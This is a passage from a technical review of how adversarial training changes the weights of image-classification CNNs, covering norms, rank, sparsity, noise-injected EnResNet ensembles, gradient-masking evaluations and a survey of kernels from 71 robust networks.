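For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test accuracy on clean images was 10.45 percentage points after standard training and 26.34 after adversarial training. On attacked images, the robust network's gap was 58.90 points, because it classified almost every training image correctly but only 41% of the test images. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise from 10.45 to 26.34 to larger norms, and the further rise to 58.90 to the extra factors that the attack adds to the bound. They suspect that networks with small weights cannot fit attacked images. The linear example in the theory section is consistent with this, since the robust classifier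 needed a longer weight vector to reach a similar loss.

The theorem gives this explanation little support, because its bounds exceed 10⁹ for networks whose gap cannot exceed 100 points. The main evidence is that norms and gaps rise and fall together. In the weight-decay experiments, both shrank as weight decay increased, but the networks also fitted their training images less well. A smaller gap therefore does not necessarily mean more robustness. At the strongest setting, the gap closed because the network had learned nothing, and its error was 90% on both training and test images, the same as guessing among ten classes.

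In a ReLU network without biases, the rescalings described earlier change the weight histogram but not the product of norms. This is an advantage of the product, but batch normalisation removes it.

Larger norms do not always go with worse generalisation either. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2019) replaced weight decay with a penalty that pulls the sum of squared weights towards a target above the level weight decay produces. Over ten runs, a ResNet-18 trained this way averaged 94.99% on clean CIFAR-10 images, against 94.76% with weight decay. In a ResNet-20 without batch normalisation, where the norm is more meaningful, the penalty raised the ℓ2 norm of the weights from 24.5 to 31.6 and accuracy stayed about the same. All these networks had standard training, so the results do not test the robust gap, but they weaken the general argument that large weights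 cause poor generalisation.

### Sharper histograms of filter averages

Wei and colleagues report sharper histograms for robust networks, but their histograms plot filter averages rather than individual weights, so they do not directly contradict these results. They cover only the first and second convolutional layers of four architectures (ResNet-18, MobileNet-v2, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-34-8). For ResNet-18, Wei and colleagues compared one standard network with three robust ones trained by different methods. The three robust histograms resembled one another, so the pattern is probably not specific to one training method.

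The spread of the averages depends on how the weights in a filter vary together, as well as on their size. If a filter has n weights with standard deviation σ and an average correlation of ρ between pairs of weights, the variance of its mean is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar w) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)$$

A filter in the second convolutional layer of ResNet-18 has 576 weights. If they are uncorrelated, the histogram of filter averages is 24 times narrower than the histogram of individual weights. A correlation of 0.01 makes the histogram of averages 2.6 times wider without changing the histogram of individual weights. A robust network could therefore have larger individual weights but a narrower histogram of filter averages than a standard one, if the weights within each filter cancel more completely.

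The choice of layers also matters. The first two convolutional layers hold about 0.3% of the weights in a ResNet-18, too few to show up in a histogram of the whole network. The weights in early layers could become more concentrated while those in later layers spread out, so Wei and colleagues' result is compatible with those of Ye and colleagues and Dinh and colleagues.

An average weight near zero fits less easily with the idea that robust networks blur their input. The weights of a blurring kernel mostly share the same sign, so their average is far from zero unless they are small, while the weights of a smooth edge detector average zero. If the robust filters in these layers are smooth, either many of them are edge detectors or their weights are small.

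### Lower rank and sparser weights in small networks

Langenberg and colleagues report in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* that adversarial training makes weight matrices sparser and lower in rank. This finding is harder to reconcile with the others. They studied a small network for handwritten digits and a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, with a budget of 0.05. The effect was strongest in the first layer and weaker in the convolutional network.

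Their effective rank is not the entropy formula given earlier. It divides the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, by the Frobenius norm:

$$r(W) = \frac{\|W\|_*}{\|W\|_F} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

For a matrix with 100 singular values, r lies between 1 and 10. For the earlier example, with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, r is 7.7, not 88. Effective sparsity falls as a matrix becomes sparser. It has the same form as r, but with the sum of the absolute weights in the numerator, and uses the same ratio of norms as Hoyer sparsity.

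Multiplying a layer by a constant changes neither measure, so a simple change of scale cannot explain these results. It also means that they may not conflict with the ResNet20 counts. Consider two layers with four weights each:

| | Weights | Below 0.001 | Effective sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0005, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 of 4 | 1.76 |
| Robust | 0.002, 0.002, 0.002, 0.1 | 0 of 4 | 1.06 |

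In this invented example, the robust layer has fewer weights near zero but is still sparser by Langenberg and colleagues' measure, because one weight is much larger than the rest. A real robust network could also show both patterns. Checking this would require calculating effective sparsity for the networks of Ye and colleagues or Dinh and colleagues.

Langenberg and colleagues produced their robust networks by continuing to train the standard ones, so the robust networks had trained for longer. Goldblum and colleagues found that networks have lower effective rank after training than at initialization. Part of the robust networks' drop in rank might therefore come from the extra training rather than from the attacks.

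Goldblum and colleagues tested the claims about rank on ResNet-18, with and without the skip connections that carry a layer's input past it. Using the same formula for effective rank, they found that robust networks need not have low rank. They also changed the rank during 15 extra epochs, or passes through the training data. They lowered it by setting small singular values to zero and retraining, and raised it by capping the large ones to make the values more equal. The table gives the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255.

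| Data and network | Rank unchanged | Rank raised | Rank lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 35.4% | 35.6% | 33.7% |
| CIFAR-10, no skip connections | 36.0% | 36.5% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 17.8% | 16.8% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100, no skip connections | 17.6% | 17.7% | 16.8% |

Lowering the rank reduced robust accuracy in all four cases, by between 0.9 and 2.0 points. Raising the rank made little difference, apart from a drop of one point in one case. These changes are small, but they don't support the idea that low rank makes a network robust.

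The standard networks behaved differently. Under a much weaker attack, with a budget of 1/255, raising the rank of the standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 cut its accuracy from 32.0% to 22.0%, while lowering the rank had almost no effect. On CIFAR-100, the same increase in rank reduced accuracy by only about half a point. Goldblum and colleagues note that their conclusion that rank and robustness are unrelated holds best for adversarially trained networks.

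The two papers therefore disagree about rank even though they use the same measure. This is likely because they differ in network size, data and how the robust networks were trained, but neither paper varies these one at a time. Goldblum and colleagues also dispute the claim about sparsity, but they publish measurements only of rank.

### Differences between layers and training methods

Some of the remaining disagreement is about which layers to examine. Mądry and colleagues found more concentrated weights in the convolutional layers of robust digit networks, but slightly less concentrated ones in the output layer. Langenberg and colleagues, who also used small greyscale images, saw the clearest effect in a first layer. The whole-network histograms of Ye and colleagues and Dinh and colleagues describe mainly the late layers of networks trained on colour photographs. The evidence fits the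 idea that adversarial training concentrates the weights in early layers and spreads out those in late ones, but it fits equally well with a difference between digits and photographs. Separate histograms for each layer, from one architecture trained on both kinds of image, could distinguish these explanations.

Weight histograms also differ between robust networks. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) compares two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary adversarial training and one also trained against small worst-case changes to its own weights, which the paper reports makes networks more robust. The histograms were similar in the early layers, but in the deeper layers the second network had smaller weights, spread more evenly around zero. Dinh and colleagues likewise found more weights near zero in an adversarially trained ensemble with injected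 noise than in an ordinary robust ResNet20.

In the matched pairs studied by Ye and colleagues and by Dinh and colleagues, the robust network has fewer weights near zero. But among adversarially trained networks, a more robust network can have smaller weights than a less robust one. So a weight histogram alone is not enough to rank networks by robustness, even when they share an architecture and a dataset.

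## Noise-injected ResNet ensembles with smoother and sparser weights

Most of the comparisons so far are between a robust network and a standard one. Dinh and colleagues also compared two adversarially trained networks, a plain ResNet20 and an ensemble of five ResNet20s with random noise added inside each. The ensemble was more robust, and its weights looked smoother and were closer to zero. This seems to support the idea that smooth weights improve robustness, but the two networks also differ in noise, averaging and number of weights.

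In *ResNets Ensemble via the Feynman-Kac Formalism to Improve Natural and Robust Accuracies* (2019), Wang, Shi and colleagues derived the ensemble design, EnResNet, from a differential equation.

### A residual network as a flow

A residual network consists of blocks that each add something to their input instead of replacing it:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l, w_l)$$

Here x_l is the input to block l, w_l are the block's weights, and F is the function the block computes from x_l and w_l. The image is x₀. After the last of the L blocks (nine in ResNet20), an output layer f turns x_L into class probabilities.

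Now treat depth as time t, running from 0 at the image to 1 after the last block, so that each block takes a time Δt = 1/L. If F̄ stands for F/Δt, each block moves x by Δt·F̄. This is the usual way to approximate, in small steps, the path of a particle with velocity F̄:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \bar F(x, w(t))$$

The image is then a point that drifts with a current, and the weights determine the current. Let u(x, t) be the answer the network would give if its features at time t were x. At t = 1 this is simply f(x). The answer stays the same as the point drifts, because the rest of its path is already fixed. Written as an equation, this is

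$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + \bar F\cdot\nabla u = 0, \qquad u(x,1) = f(x)$$

The first term is the change in u over time at a fixed position, and the second is the change from moving with the current. They cancel along the path. This is a transport equation, and solving it backwards from t = 1 to t = 0 gives u(x, 0), the network's output as a function of the image.

On this account, adversarial examples exist because the current can vary sharply from place to place. It may carry two nearly identical images to distant points with different outputs, so u(x, 0) changes abruptly between them. This picture is only approximate for a real network such as ResNet20, which changes the number and size of its channels twice, so its features don't stay in one space. Wang, Shi and colleagues set this problem aside.

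### What diffusion adds

To make u(x, 0) less abrupt, Wang, Shi and colleagues add a diffusion term:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + \bar F\cdot\nabla u + \tfrac12\sigma^2\Delta u = 0$$

Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u in each coordinate direction, and σ sets the strength of the diffusion. The term blends the value of u at each point with the values around it, much as heat spreads through metal.

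For example, suppose there is one feature x and no transport term, and f jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. Without diffusion, a tiny step across zero reverses the answer. With diffusion, u(x, 0) is f blurred by a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For σ = 0.1, the steepest slope of u(x, 0) is about 4, so shifting x by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.04.

For the general case, Wang, Shi and colleagues cite a theorem that holds when σ is at most 1:

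$$|u(x+\delta,0)-u(x,0)| \;\le\; C\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The constant α is positive, and C depends on the number of dimensions and on the sizes of f and F̄. Without values for α and C, the theorem gives no guarantee for a particular budget such as 8/255. Stronger diffusion can also blur real differences between classes and lower clean accuracy.

### From the Feynman-Kac formula to EnResNet

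Nobody can solve this equation on a grid for images. Ten grid points for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph would make 10³⁰⁷² points. The Feynman-Kac formula avoids the grid by expressing the solution at a single image x̂ as an average over random paths:

$$u(\hat x,0) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x(1)) \,\big|\, x(0)=\hat x\big], \qquad dx = \bar F\,dt + \sigma\,dB$$

𝔼 denotes the average, and B is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. Each run starts at the image, follows the flow with random noise added along the way, and gives an answer at the end. The answers from many runs are then averaged.

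Translated back into a network, the jolts become Gaussian noise added to each block:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l,w_l) + \epsilon_l, \qquad \epsilon_l \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The ensemble averages the outputs of n noisy networks trained together by adversarial training. With ResNet20 as the base, an ensemble of two is called En₂ResNet20 and an ensemble of five is called En₅ResNet20.

EnResNet departs from the formula in two ways. Wang, Shi and colleagues scale the noise to the spread of each block's output, so σ is not constant. More importantly, the formula averages many runs through one current, whereas each copy in EnResNet has its own weights and therefore its own current. En₂ResNet20, for example, has twice as many weights as ResNet20. EnResNet is thus at least as much an ordinary ensemble as a numerical solution of the equation.

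Dinh and colleagues tested the theory by removing the skip connections, so that each block replaces its input and the transport equation no longer applies. Clean accuracy fell by 1.2 points for En₂ResNet20 and only 0.6 for ResNet20, which they read as confirmation that the skip connections are crucial. But En₂ResNet20's lead under a 20-step attack barely changed, from 2.77 points to 2.70, so most of the ensemble's added robustness does not depend on the equation.

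### One layer of weights

Before plotting the weights, Dinh and colleagues predicted that those of an EnResNet should look smoother than those of a ResNet. They argue that diffusion can make the current F̄ more regular as well as u. The step from a more regular F̄ to smoother weights is only an analogy, because a block can compute a smooth function without having smooth kernels.

They trained ResNet20 and En₅ResNet20 adversarially with the same settings and picked one convolutional layer at random, which has 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3×3 kernels. They plotted this layer's weights for ResNet20 and for the first of the five copies in the ensemble. In the ensemble's copy, neighbouring weights were closer to each other and the histogram of weights was more concentrated at zero, as predicted. They judged the smoothness by eye, without measuring it.

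The plots also showed that the ensemble's weights were much smaller, and this alone would bring neighbours closer together.

Averaging alone could make the weights smaller. The output of En₅ResNet20 is the mean of five networks, so each copy receives only a fifth of the gradient. The balance formula for batch-normalised layers in the previous section then implies weights about √5, or 2.2, times smaller. This estimate, made for this reference, assumes equal weight decay and learning rates and ignores any effect of the noise on the gradients. Smaller weights would give a narrower histogram and neighbouring weights closer in value, even if the noise had no effect on the kernels. Dividing the summed neighbour difference D by each kernel's ℓ2 norm would have distinguished this effect of averaging from smoothing caused by the noise.

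The layer's position also matters, because the frequency argument for smooth kernels applies only to the first layer. In a standard ResNet20, layers of this shape are in the last third of the network, where the feature maps are 8×8 and adjacent weights apply to features four pixels apart in the input image.

### Accuracy, noise and size

The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracies that Dinh and colleagues report for a budget of 8/255. The 20-step attack is PGD without a random start, and NAttack uses no gradients.

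| Network | Clean images | 20-step attack | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 76.07% | 47.25% | 45.88% |
| En₂ResNet20 | 80.34% | 50.02% | 49.35% |
| En₅ResNet20 | 81.41% | 51.60% | 50.21% |

The network with the smoother-looking weights is also more robust, by about 4.3 points under either attack. NAttack is slightly more effective than the gradient attack, but this is also true against the noise-free ResNet20, so the noise isn't an obvious cause.

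Two controls in the original EnResNet paper help explain the lead. Wang, Shi and colleagues trained a single ResNet20 with noise, which they call En₁ResNet20, and a pair of ResNet20s without noise.

| Network | Clean images | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 75.11% | 46.03% |
| Two copies, no noise | 75.75% | 47.28% |
| One copy, noise | 77.21% | 49.06% |
| Two copies, noise | 80.34% | 50.06% |
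| Five copies, noise | 82.52% | 51.48% |

Noise alone added 3.0 points of robust accuracy with no extra weights, and a second copy of the network without noise added 1.3. The smaller gain may be partly chance, because the plain ResNet20 scored 46.03% in one paper and 47.25% in the other with nearly identical training.

The further gain from using five noisy copies instead of one probably comes from the additional weights rather than from averaging out the noise. In *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, Däubener and Fischer (2022) kept the weight distribution fixed and varied the number of random draws averaged for each prediction. Increasing the draws from 1 to 100 changed accuracy under attack by less than a percentage point in five of their six networks. They used small networks and a one-step attack, so their results are only loosely comparable to EnResNet's.

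These controls would also have been the right networks to plot, but neither paper shows their weights. If the single noisy ResNet20 had smooth kernels, the noise would be responsible, and if the noise-free pair had them, the averaging would be.

Network size accounts for much of the remaining difference. Dinh and colleagues compared En₂ResNet20, which has about 0.54 million weights, with ResNet38, a deeper single network with about 0.56 million. Their accuracies under the 20-step attack were 50.02% and 49.81%, which is effectively a tie because sampling error alone is about half a point with 10,000 test images. En₂ResNet20 still led by 2.3 points on clean images and 5.1 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

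### Attacks on a network that keeps changing

A noisy network gives a different gradient each time it processes the same image. An attacker who uses a single gradient partly follows the noise, so the network may look more robust than it is. Expectation over transformation reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over K runs before each step. The mean squared error of the average is proportional to 1/K.

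For a linear classifier with random weights, Däubener and Fischer work out exactly when an attack δ fails. Let m be the margin by which the correct class leads on the clean image at prediction time, g the gradient of that margin, and θ the angle between the attack and the best direction at that moment. With two classes and an angle below 90 degrees, the attack fails if

$$\|\delta\|_2 \;<\; \frac{m}{\|g\|_2\,\cos\theta}$$

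Averaging over more runs makes θ smaller and the attack stronger. But θ doesn't reach zero, because the network draws fresh noise for the prediction, which an attacker can't know in advance. Some of the protection from randomness is therefore real, but it is hard to find out how much.

Wang, Shi and colleagues averaged their attack gradients over five runs. As a further check, they attacked EnResNets with standard training. Accuracy fell to 0.03% or less, and they concluded that gradient masking plays no important role. The result shows that noise is not the sole source of robustness, but noise might still add a few points of apparent robustness to a network that adversarial training has already made robust.

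Noise made a similar defence look more robust than it was. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied parametric noise injection, which learns how much noise to add to a network's weights or to its layers' outputs. They trained ResNet-50 adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255. Its accuracy under ordinary PGD was 50.94% without noise and 55.12% with noise on the layers' outputs, the variant closest to EnResNet. When they averaged the gradients over 25 runs, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 42.64%. Every variant they tried, on two architectures, fell below its noise-free baseline under this averaged attack. The defence had passed the usual five-point checklist for gradient masking.

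Five runs per step may also be too few. In tests of the noise defence DIGN without its final filter, Ye and colleagues measured 74.90% accuracy under PGD with 5 runs per step, 70.33% with 20 and 68.67% with 30. They also added noise to the input of an adversarially trained network without retraining it, and its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.99% to 39.04%, so noise can evidently hurt a robust network that was not trained with it. By contrast, *Learn2Perturb* (2020), which trains a network together with noise in its layers, reports 53.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with gradients averaged over 80 runs.

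EnResNet has had one independent test. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked the adversarially trained En₅ResNet20 with gradients averaged over 20 runs. They left out FAB, which makes perturbations so small that a little noise can undo them. They measured a robust accuracy of 45.56%, compared with the published 51.48%.

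Stronger attacks also lower the scores of noise-free networks. In the same evaluation, the network of Mądry and colleagues lost 3.0 points and En₅ResNet20 lost 5.9. Croce and Hein did not test the plain ResNet20, but if it also lost 3.0 points, it would score about 43%, and the ensemble's lead would shrink from 5.5 points to about 2.5.

Even 45.56% may be too high. The gradient-free Square attack left En₅ResNet20 at 78.61%, close to its clean accuracy, probably because noise in the network's scores hides whether a random change has helped the attack. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) likewise found that Square behaved differently from other attacks on networks with internal noise. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) concludes that AutoAttack is ineffective against networks that randomly transform their input,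 after a simpler attack with averaged gradients did more damage. EnResNet puts its randomness elsewhere, so this result casts doubt on the 45.56% figure but doesn't disprove it.

### Pruning the ensemble

An ensemble whose weights are already close to zero should be easier to prune. Dinh and colleagues tested this by pruning whole channels during adversarial training. Their method keeps a second copy of the weights, in which every channel with a norm below a fixed threshold is set to zero, and pulls the trained weights towards this copy. At equal settings, 41.48% of the channels in En₂ResNet20 ended up at zero, compared with 8.00% in ResNet20.

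The table also includes a stronger setting. The third column, calculated for this reference, is the number of channels left divided by the number in one unpruned ResNet20.

| Network and pruning | Channels at zero | Channels left | Clean images | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, none | 0% | 1.00 | 76.07% | 47.25% |
| ResNet20, mild | 8.00% | 0.92 | 75.91% | 47.14% |
| ResNet20, strong | 25.33% | 0.75 | 71.84% | 45.21% |
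| En₂ResNet20, none | 0% | 2.00 | 80.34% | 50.02% |
| En₂ResNet20, mild | 41.48% | 1.17 | 78.28% | 49.58% |
| En₂ResNet20, strong | 56.74% | 0.87 | 75.87% | 47.77% |

En₂ResNet20 starts with twice as many channels as ResNet20, so after mild pruning it is sparser but still larger. Strong pruning makes it slightly smaller than one ResNet20, and its accuracy on clean images and under the 20-step attack is then about the same as the unpruned ResNet20's. It is still more accurate under the Carlini–Wagner attack, at 65.41% compared with 59.30%.

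Using the same settings also doesn't treat the networks quite equally, because the threshold is an absolute number. A network with smaller weights loses more channels, even where the smaller scale doesn't affect what the network computes. Each copy in En₂ResNet20 receives half the gradient, which by the earlier estimate would make its weights about 1.4 times smaller.

ResNet38 is the fairer comparison for En₂ResNet20 because the two start with nearly the same number of weights. At the mild setting, 17.67% of ResNet38's channels ended up at zero, less than half the share in En₂ResNet20. Despite this large difference in sparsity, the two networks were almost equally robust to the 20-step attack, scoring 49.35% and 49.58%.

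## A survey of kernels from 71 robust models

Most of the comparisons so far cover one or two pairs of networks, and some cover a single layer. Gavrikov and Keuper examined every 3×3 kernel in 71 robust networks. On average, these networks had fewer kernels near zero, more varied kernel shapes and less repetition among filters than standard networks of the same designs. The differences were largest in the first layer, where the robust networks had simpler kernels than the standard ones, and in the deepest layers, where they had more complex kernels.

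### Comparing kernel shapes

The 71 networks come from the ℓ∞ leaderboard of RobustBench. They span 13 architectures and three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet) and contain 615,863,744 kernels. For each architecture, Gavrikov and Keuper trained a standard network without extra data or any method for improving robustness. Their training recipe gave poor accuracy on ImageNet, so there they used pretrained networks from timm, a public library of image models.

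The survey first removes the kernels that count as sparse under its 1% rule, then divides each remaining kernel by its largest absolute weight. After this step, a flat kernel with weights of 1/3 and one with weights of 1/100 are identical. The comparison of shapes therefore avoids most of the scale problem that affects weight histograms.

Next, they run a principal component analysis, as for variance entropy, but on the kernels of all the networks together. Each kernel k is then the average kernel plus a mixture of the nine resulting shapes, v₁ to v₉:

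$$k = \bar k + \sum_{i=1}^{9} c_i v_i$$

The nine coefficients cᵢ describe the kernel completely. For each coefficient, Gavrikov and Keuper draw one histogram for the robust networks, Pᵢ, and one for the standard networks, Qᵢ. They measure how far the two differ with a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{9} \hat a_i \sum_{x} \big(P_i(x)-Q_i(x)\big)\,\log\frac{P_i(x)}{Q_i(x)}$$

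Here x runs over the bins of the histogram and âᵢ is the share of the variance that shape i explains. The divergence is 0 if the histograms are identical and grows as they separate. With natural logarithms, it equals d² for two bell curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart. A divergence of 0.55 corresponds to a shift of about three quarters of a standard deviation, and 0.01 to a tenth of one.

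The earlier survey *CNN Filter DB* helps estimate how much of this could be chance. Retraining a small ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with new random seeds produced kernel divergences below 0.00053. For MobileNetV2, a compact design for phones, they were below 0.026. The comparison is rough because that survey did not remove sparse kernels first.

### Results by dataset

The table gives averages over the networks for each dataset. Robust accuracy is the RobustBench figure, with a budget of 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet.

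| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 kernels per network | 9.1 million | 9.3 million | 2.0 million |
| Clean accuracy, standard | 92.2% | 72.7% | 78.5% |
| Clean accuracy, robust | 86.9% | 62.2% | 60.7% |
| Robust accuracy, robust | 56.7% | 29.0% | 30.8% |
| Divergence between robust and standard kernels | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The divergence on CIFAR-10 is far larger than any caused by changing the seed. On ImageNet it is smaller than the variation that changing the seed can cause in MobileNetV2, so the survey provides little evidence that adversarial training changes the overall mix of kernel shapes there.

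Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that harder datasets reduce the difference between robust and normal networks. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, and its networks are about the same size. But the robust networks are much less robust on CIFAR-100, which could also reduce the difference. For ImageNet, they think the similarity is more likely due to the networks' weaker robustness and to their having less than a quarter as many kernels.

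### More variety and fewer empty kernels

The nine principal shapes are almost the same whether they are fitted to robust or standard kernels, but the two kinds of network use them in different proportions. One shape explains 67% of the variance in standard networks, while the top three shapes in robust networks explain 39%, 21% and 14%. By the entropy formula, standard networks effectively use about 3.3 shapes and robust networks about 5.6.

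When one shape dominates, most kernels are versions of it. For example, if half the kernels in a layer have nine weights of 1 and the other half have nine weights of −1, one shape accounts for every kernel. These percentages are calculated from the pooled kernels of all the networks, and the largest networks contribute the most kernels. On CIFAR-10, the number of kernels per network has a standard deviation of 10.5 million, which is larger than the mean.

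Gavrikov and Keuper also scored each layer separately. In standard networks, the share of sparse kernels varied greatly between layers and networks. Robust networks had fewer sparse kernels and varied less, except in the first layer and, on CIFAR-10, the deepest layers. This agrees with Ye and colleagues and Dinh and colleagues, who found fewer individual weights near zero after adversarial training. The result is also stronger evidence than Dinh and colleagues' count, because rescaling a whole layer cannot affect the 1% rule.

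Variance entropy, the measure of variety within a layer, fell towards the end of both kinds of network, but later and less steeply in the robust ones. Orthogonality between filters rose with depth in robust networks until the last tenth of the layers, whereas in standard networks it rose at first and then declined.

Part of that rise would occur even with random filters, which score higher when they have more weights. In a WideResNet-34-10, a wide 34-layer design common in this literature, random filters would score about 0.85 in the first layer and 0.99 in the last. The decline in standard networks is more informative because it means their deep filters partly repeat one another.

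All three differences shrank from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 to ImageNet. Gavrikov and Keuper call the ImageNet results less conclusive, because the standard networks already scored close to the best possible values and there were few networks to compare. *CNN Filter DB* had reported a clearer contrast on ImageNet, with almost no sparse kernels in the deeper layers of robust networks. But it compared the robust networks with a large collection of ImageNet classifiers with many different architectures, which may explain some of the contrast.

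### Opposite changes in the first and deepest layers

Gavrikov and Keuper divided each network into tenths by depth and treated the first layer separately to see where the differences lie. On both CIFAR datasets, the divergence was low through most of the network and high in the last fifth. On ImageNet, it peaked in the eighth tenth and was minimal after that. The CIFAR networks also showed a sharp peak in the first layer, but it disappeared when they added the second layer's kernels.

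This disappearance is weak evidence about the first layer, which has only 48 kernels in a WideResNet-34-10. The second layer has 2,560, so it determines the combined result. The disappearance does suggest that the second layer differs little between robust and standard networks. The first layer's histograms are noisy because it has so few kernels, and some of the peak could be chance, but pictures of the kernels show a clear difference.

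The standard networks' first layers contain varied kernels. Almost all the robust networks instead have many first-layer filters that compute a weighted sum of one pixel's red, green and blue values. Gavrikov and Keuper propose that these filters, combined with ReLU, act as thresholds, like the single-weight filters that Mądry and colleagues found in digit networks.

For example, suppose such a filter adds the three colour values, subtracts 1.5 and applies ReLU. With a budget of 8/255, any pixel whose colours add up to less than 1.4 gives exactly zero, with or without an attack. A filter with the signs reversed does the same for pixels whose colours add up to more than 1.6. The two filters therefore remove the perturbation from different parts of the image. Gavrikov and Keuper show this for one robust WideResNet-34-10 and one photograph, where different filters remove the perturbation from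 the cat, the foreground or the background.

Threshold filters are therefore not limited to black-and-white digits or large budgets, which weakens the earlier explanation of the two filter patterns. The result is also hard to reconcile with the findings of Wang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, who each saw smoother first-layer kernels in a robust network trained on CIFAR-10. The architectures differ, and judging kernels by eye may also contribute to the discrepancy. A kernel whose only non-zero weight is at its centre blurs nothing, but eight of its twelve neighbouring pairs are identical because both weights are zero, so someone comparing colours could mistake it for a smooth kernel.

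The pattern reverses in the deepest layers, where most of the standard network's kernels resemble a Gaussian blur, with similar weights that fade towards the edges. The robust network's kernels have more structure and look more capable of complex operations. Gavrikov and Keuper illustrate this with randomly chosen kernels from the last convolutional layer of a WideResNet-34-10, and report the same difference in several deep layers.

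The blurs in the last convolutional layer may arise because a WideResNet averages each final channel over all positions before it classifies the image. If the network did nothing between that layer and the averaging, only the sum of a kernel's nine weights would matter, apart from effects at the image's border. Weight decay would then favour nine equal weights, because for kernels that sum to 1, the squared weights add up to 1 for a spike but only 1/9 for a flat kernel. The network applies ReLU before averaging, so this argument is only approximate, and it does not explain the blurs in earlier layers.

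On this evidence, adversarial training does not make the whole network smoother and, if anything, makes the deepest kernels less smooth. But Gavrikov and Keuper judged smoothness by eye, since none of their scores measures differences between neighbouring weights. They published the kernels as *CNN-Filter-DB-Robust* (2022), a 16.1-gigabyte dataset, so anyone could calculate the sum of these differences for every layer.

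### Unused capacity

Gavrikov and Keuper explain most of their results by spare capacity, much as Ye and colleagues did. A large network needs only some of its kernels to classify clean CIFAR-10 images, and the rest end up near zero or repeat one another. Classifying attacked images is harder and requires more of the kernels.

*CNN Filter DB* supports the first half of this account. Gavrikov and Keuper trained the same set of architectures with identical settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Many of these networks were much larger than necessary, since the smallest versions performed almost as well. The CIFAR-10 networks had more sparse kernels, and their kernels lost variety faster with depth, with entropy close to zero in some deep layers. A harder task therefore seems to reduce sparsity and repetition even without attacks, so these changes are not specific to robustness.

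A later study tests whether robust networks really use more of their layers. Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, compared fifty ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, 14 of them adversarially with budgets of different sizes. They replaced one layer's weights at a time with random values and measured the change in the network's output probabilities:

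$$\text{criticality} = 1 - \frac{p\cdot q}{\|p\|_2\,\|q\|_2}$$

Here p and q are the lists of class probabilities before and after the replacement. A layer with a criticality near 0 contributes little more than random weights would. They averaged the result over 10,000 images and three random draws.

Average criticality rose with the attack budget, equally for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. This supports the capacity explanation well, because every network had the same architecture and training data. Criticality rose mainly in the first two of the network's four stages, while the last stage hardly changed or became slightly less important. This only partly matches the kernel survey, which found little change in either the early layers or the last layers of ImageNet networks. Early layers can apparently become more important without much change in the shapes of their kernels.

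Networks trained with PixMix, a method that blends training images with other pictures, had the highest average criticality and no dispensable layers, so high criticality doesn't require adversarial training either.

Gavrikov and Keuper also propose, but did not test, that attacks work by activating the leftover parts of a network. This seems unlikely for kernels near zero, which pass on little of any signal, but more plausible for repeated filters, which can enlarge a perturbation far more than perpendicular filters can.

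Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that good kernels are not sufficient for robustness, since the standard ImageNet networks had very few sparse kernels and a great variety of shapes, yet were not robust. They think such kernels should be necessary in theory, but the question remains open because a survey of trained networks cannot show what would happen to a robust network if its kernels became sparse or repetitive.

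### Differences in data and training recipe

The robust and standard networks share an architecture but often differ in most other ways. Some of the robust networks had extra training data, but none of the standard networks on CIFAR did. If harder or more varied data reduce sparsity by themselves, the comparison exaggerates the effect of adversarial training.

The training recipes differ too. The robust networks came from many research groups. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) studied the confidence of 71 robust networks from the same leaderboard and gave the recipe for their standard CIFAR counterparts: a weight decay of 0.01, a learning rate of 0.01 that fell tenfold every 30 epochs, batches of 256 images and 125 epochs. The two papers describe their standard networks in nearly identical words, so the kernel survey probably used the same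 ones.

Under this recipe, and assuming the usual form of momentum with the published setting of 0.9, weight decay would shrink a kernel that received no gradient from the loss to about 0.15% of its initial size. If the largest weights in the layer kept their size, the kernel would easily count as sparse. With a weight decay of 0.0005 and everything else unchanged, the kernel would keep about 72% of its size and would not count as sparse. The share of sparse kernels therefore depends on the recipe as well as on how many kernels the network needs. A higher learning rate or longer training has the same effect as stronger weight decay, so the direction of the bias depends on each robust network's settings.

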